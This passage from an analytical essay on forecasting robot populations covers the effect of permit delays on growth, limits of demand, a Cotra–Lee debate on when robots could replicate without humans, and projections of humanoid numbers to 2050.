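Binder's fastest estimates, with doubling times of four to eight months, assume that AI removes all regulatory delay. Real delays would matter a great deal at such speeds. If new capital has to wait τ years before it comes into use, and wear is negligible, the growth rate r satisfies

r = b × e^(−rτ)

An economy that would otherwise double every year doubles every two years if new machines sit idle for two years awaiting permits, and about every three years if they sit idle for five (own calculation). Obtaining permits before construction starts would slow growth less, because no machines would sit idle.

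Governments could also refuse permission altogether. Binder replies that companies would then build elsewhere, and that countries that refused would fall behind. This argument is stronger for a whole country than for a particular site, since factories need land, power lines and often the consent of people living nearby.

Demand could limit growth even if permits and materials didn't. Another reader of Binder's series asks who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or about seven years if output doubles every two years (own calculation). After that, growth would have to come from new wants or from rivalry between states and companies. Other readers point out that an arms race has no natural limit, but forecasts of household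 and workplace robots don't cover that kind of demand.

### Robots have to be good enough first

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and robots could maintain and expand their own numbers without any human help. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

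Cotra expects the robots' intelligence to be a bigger obstacle than their bodies, while Lee is more worried about hands, energy use and repairs. Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If such robots couldn't be repaired, each would have to build more than one other during its week of life, a rate of more than 52 a year, for the fleet to grow (own calculation). Robots' ability to repair each other would therefore matter almost as much as their ability to build each other.

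Lee also doubts that written instructions contain everything robots would need to know. He thinks that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on such work, and that more capable systems could learn it by trial and error.

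Jones and Tonetti argue in a preliminary paper that the last few human tasks, which they call "weak links", limit output even when machines do most of the work. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could support a twentyfold rise in production. That assumes they have the right skills and live in the right places. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site for the 1% of the job that a robot can't do.

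Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. If such a prototype appeared in 2030, that number would be reached between 2040 and 2050 (own calculation). Even a sceptic's production timetable is therefore compatible with Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots, if the technology comes early enough.

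### Which checks still hold

The stock and flow accounting applies whether people or robots build the robots. If the stock doubles to a billion in a year, factories must have built at least 500 million robots that year, more than six times the number of passenger cars made in 2025 (own calculation).

Service life still matters, first because bL has to exceed 1 and later because fast growth can leave factories idle. On a logistic curve that starts by doubling every year (k = 0.69) and has a ceiling of 3 billion robots, first purchases would peak at about 520 million a year. If robots last ten years, replacements would eventually require only 300 million robots a year, so output would have to fall sharply (own calculation).

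Using robots to build robots doesn't change the number of parts in each one. Robots could help build reducer factories and so raise the present limit of 500,000 humanoids a year. But if robot output doubles every year, reducer output must double too, unless simpler designs use fewer reducers.

Past growth rates are a weaker guide. The band of forecasts worked out earlier allows growth of at most 75% a year, and a fleet that doubles every year would exceed it. On the band's middle path, 7.5 million humanoids are in use in 2035. If they could double every year from then on, slowing only as they approached the same ceiling of a billion, the results would be as follows (own calculation):

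| Year | Middle path | Doubling every year after 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 55 million | 196 million |
| 2045 | 305 million | 886 million |
| 2050 | 769 million | 996 million |

The feedback more than triples the figure for 2040 but adds only 30% by 2050, because the ceiling is held fixed. The ceiling might well rise, though, since ceilings based on households and existing jobs leave out robots that would build other robots, mines and power stations. Forethought's physical limit is too high to use instead. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, or about 10,000 for each person in a world of 10 billion (own calculation). A forecaster who expects robots to build robots therefore needs a separate estimate of how much people, companies and governments would want the robots to produce.
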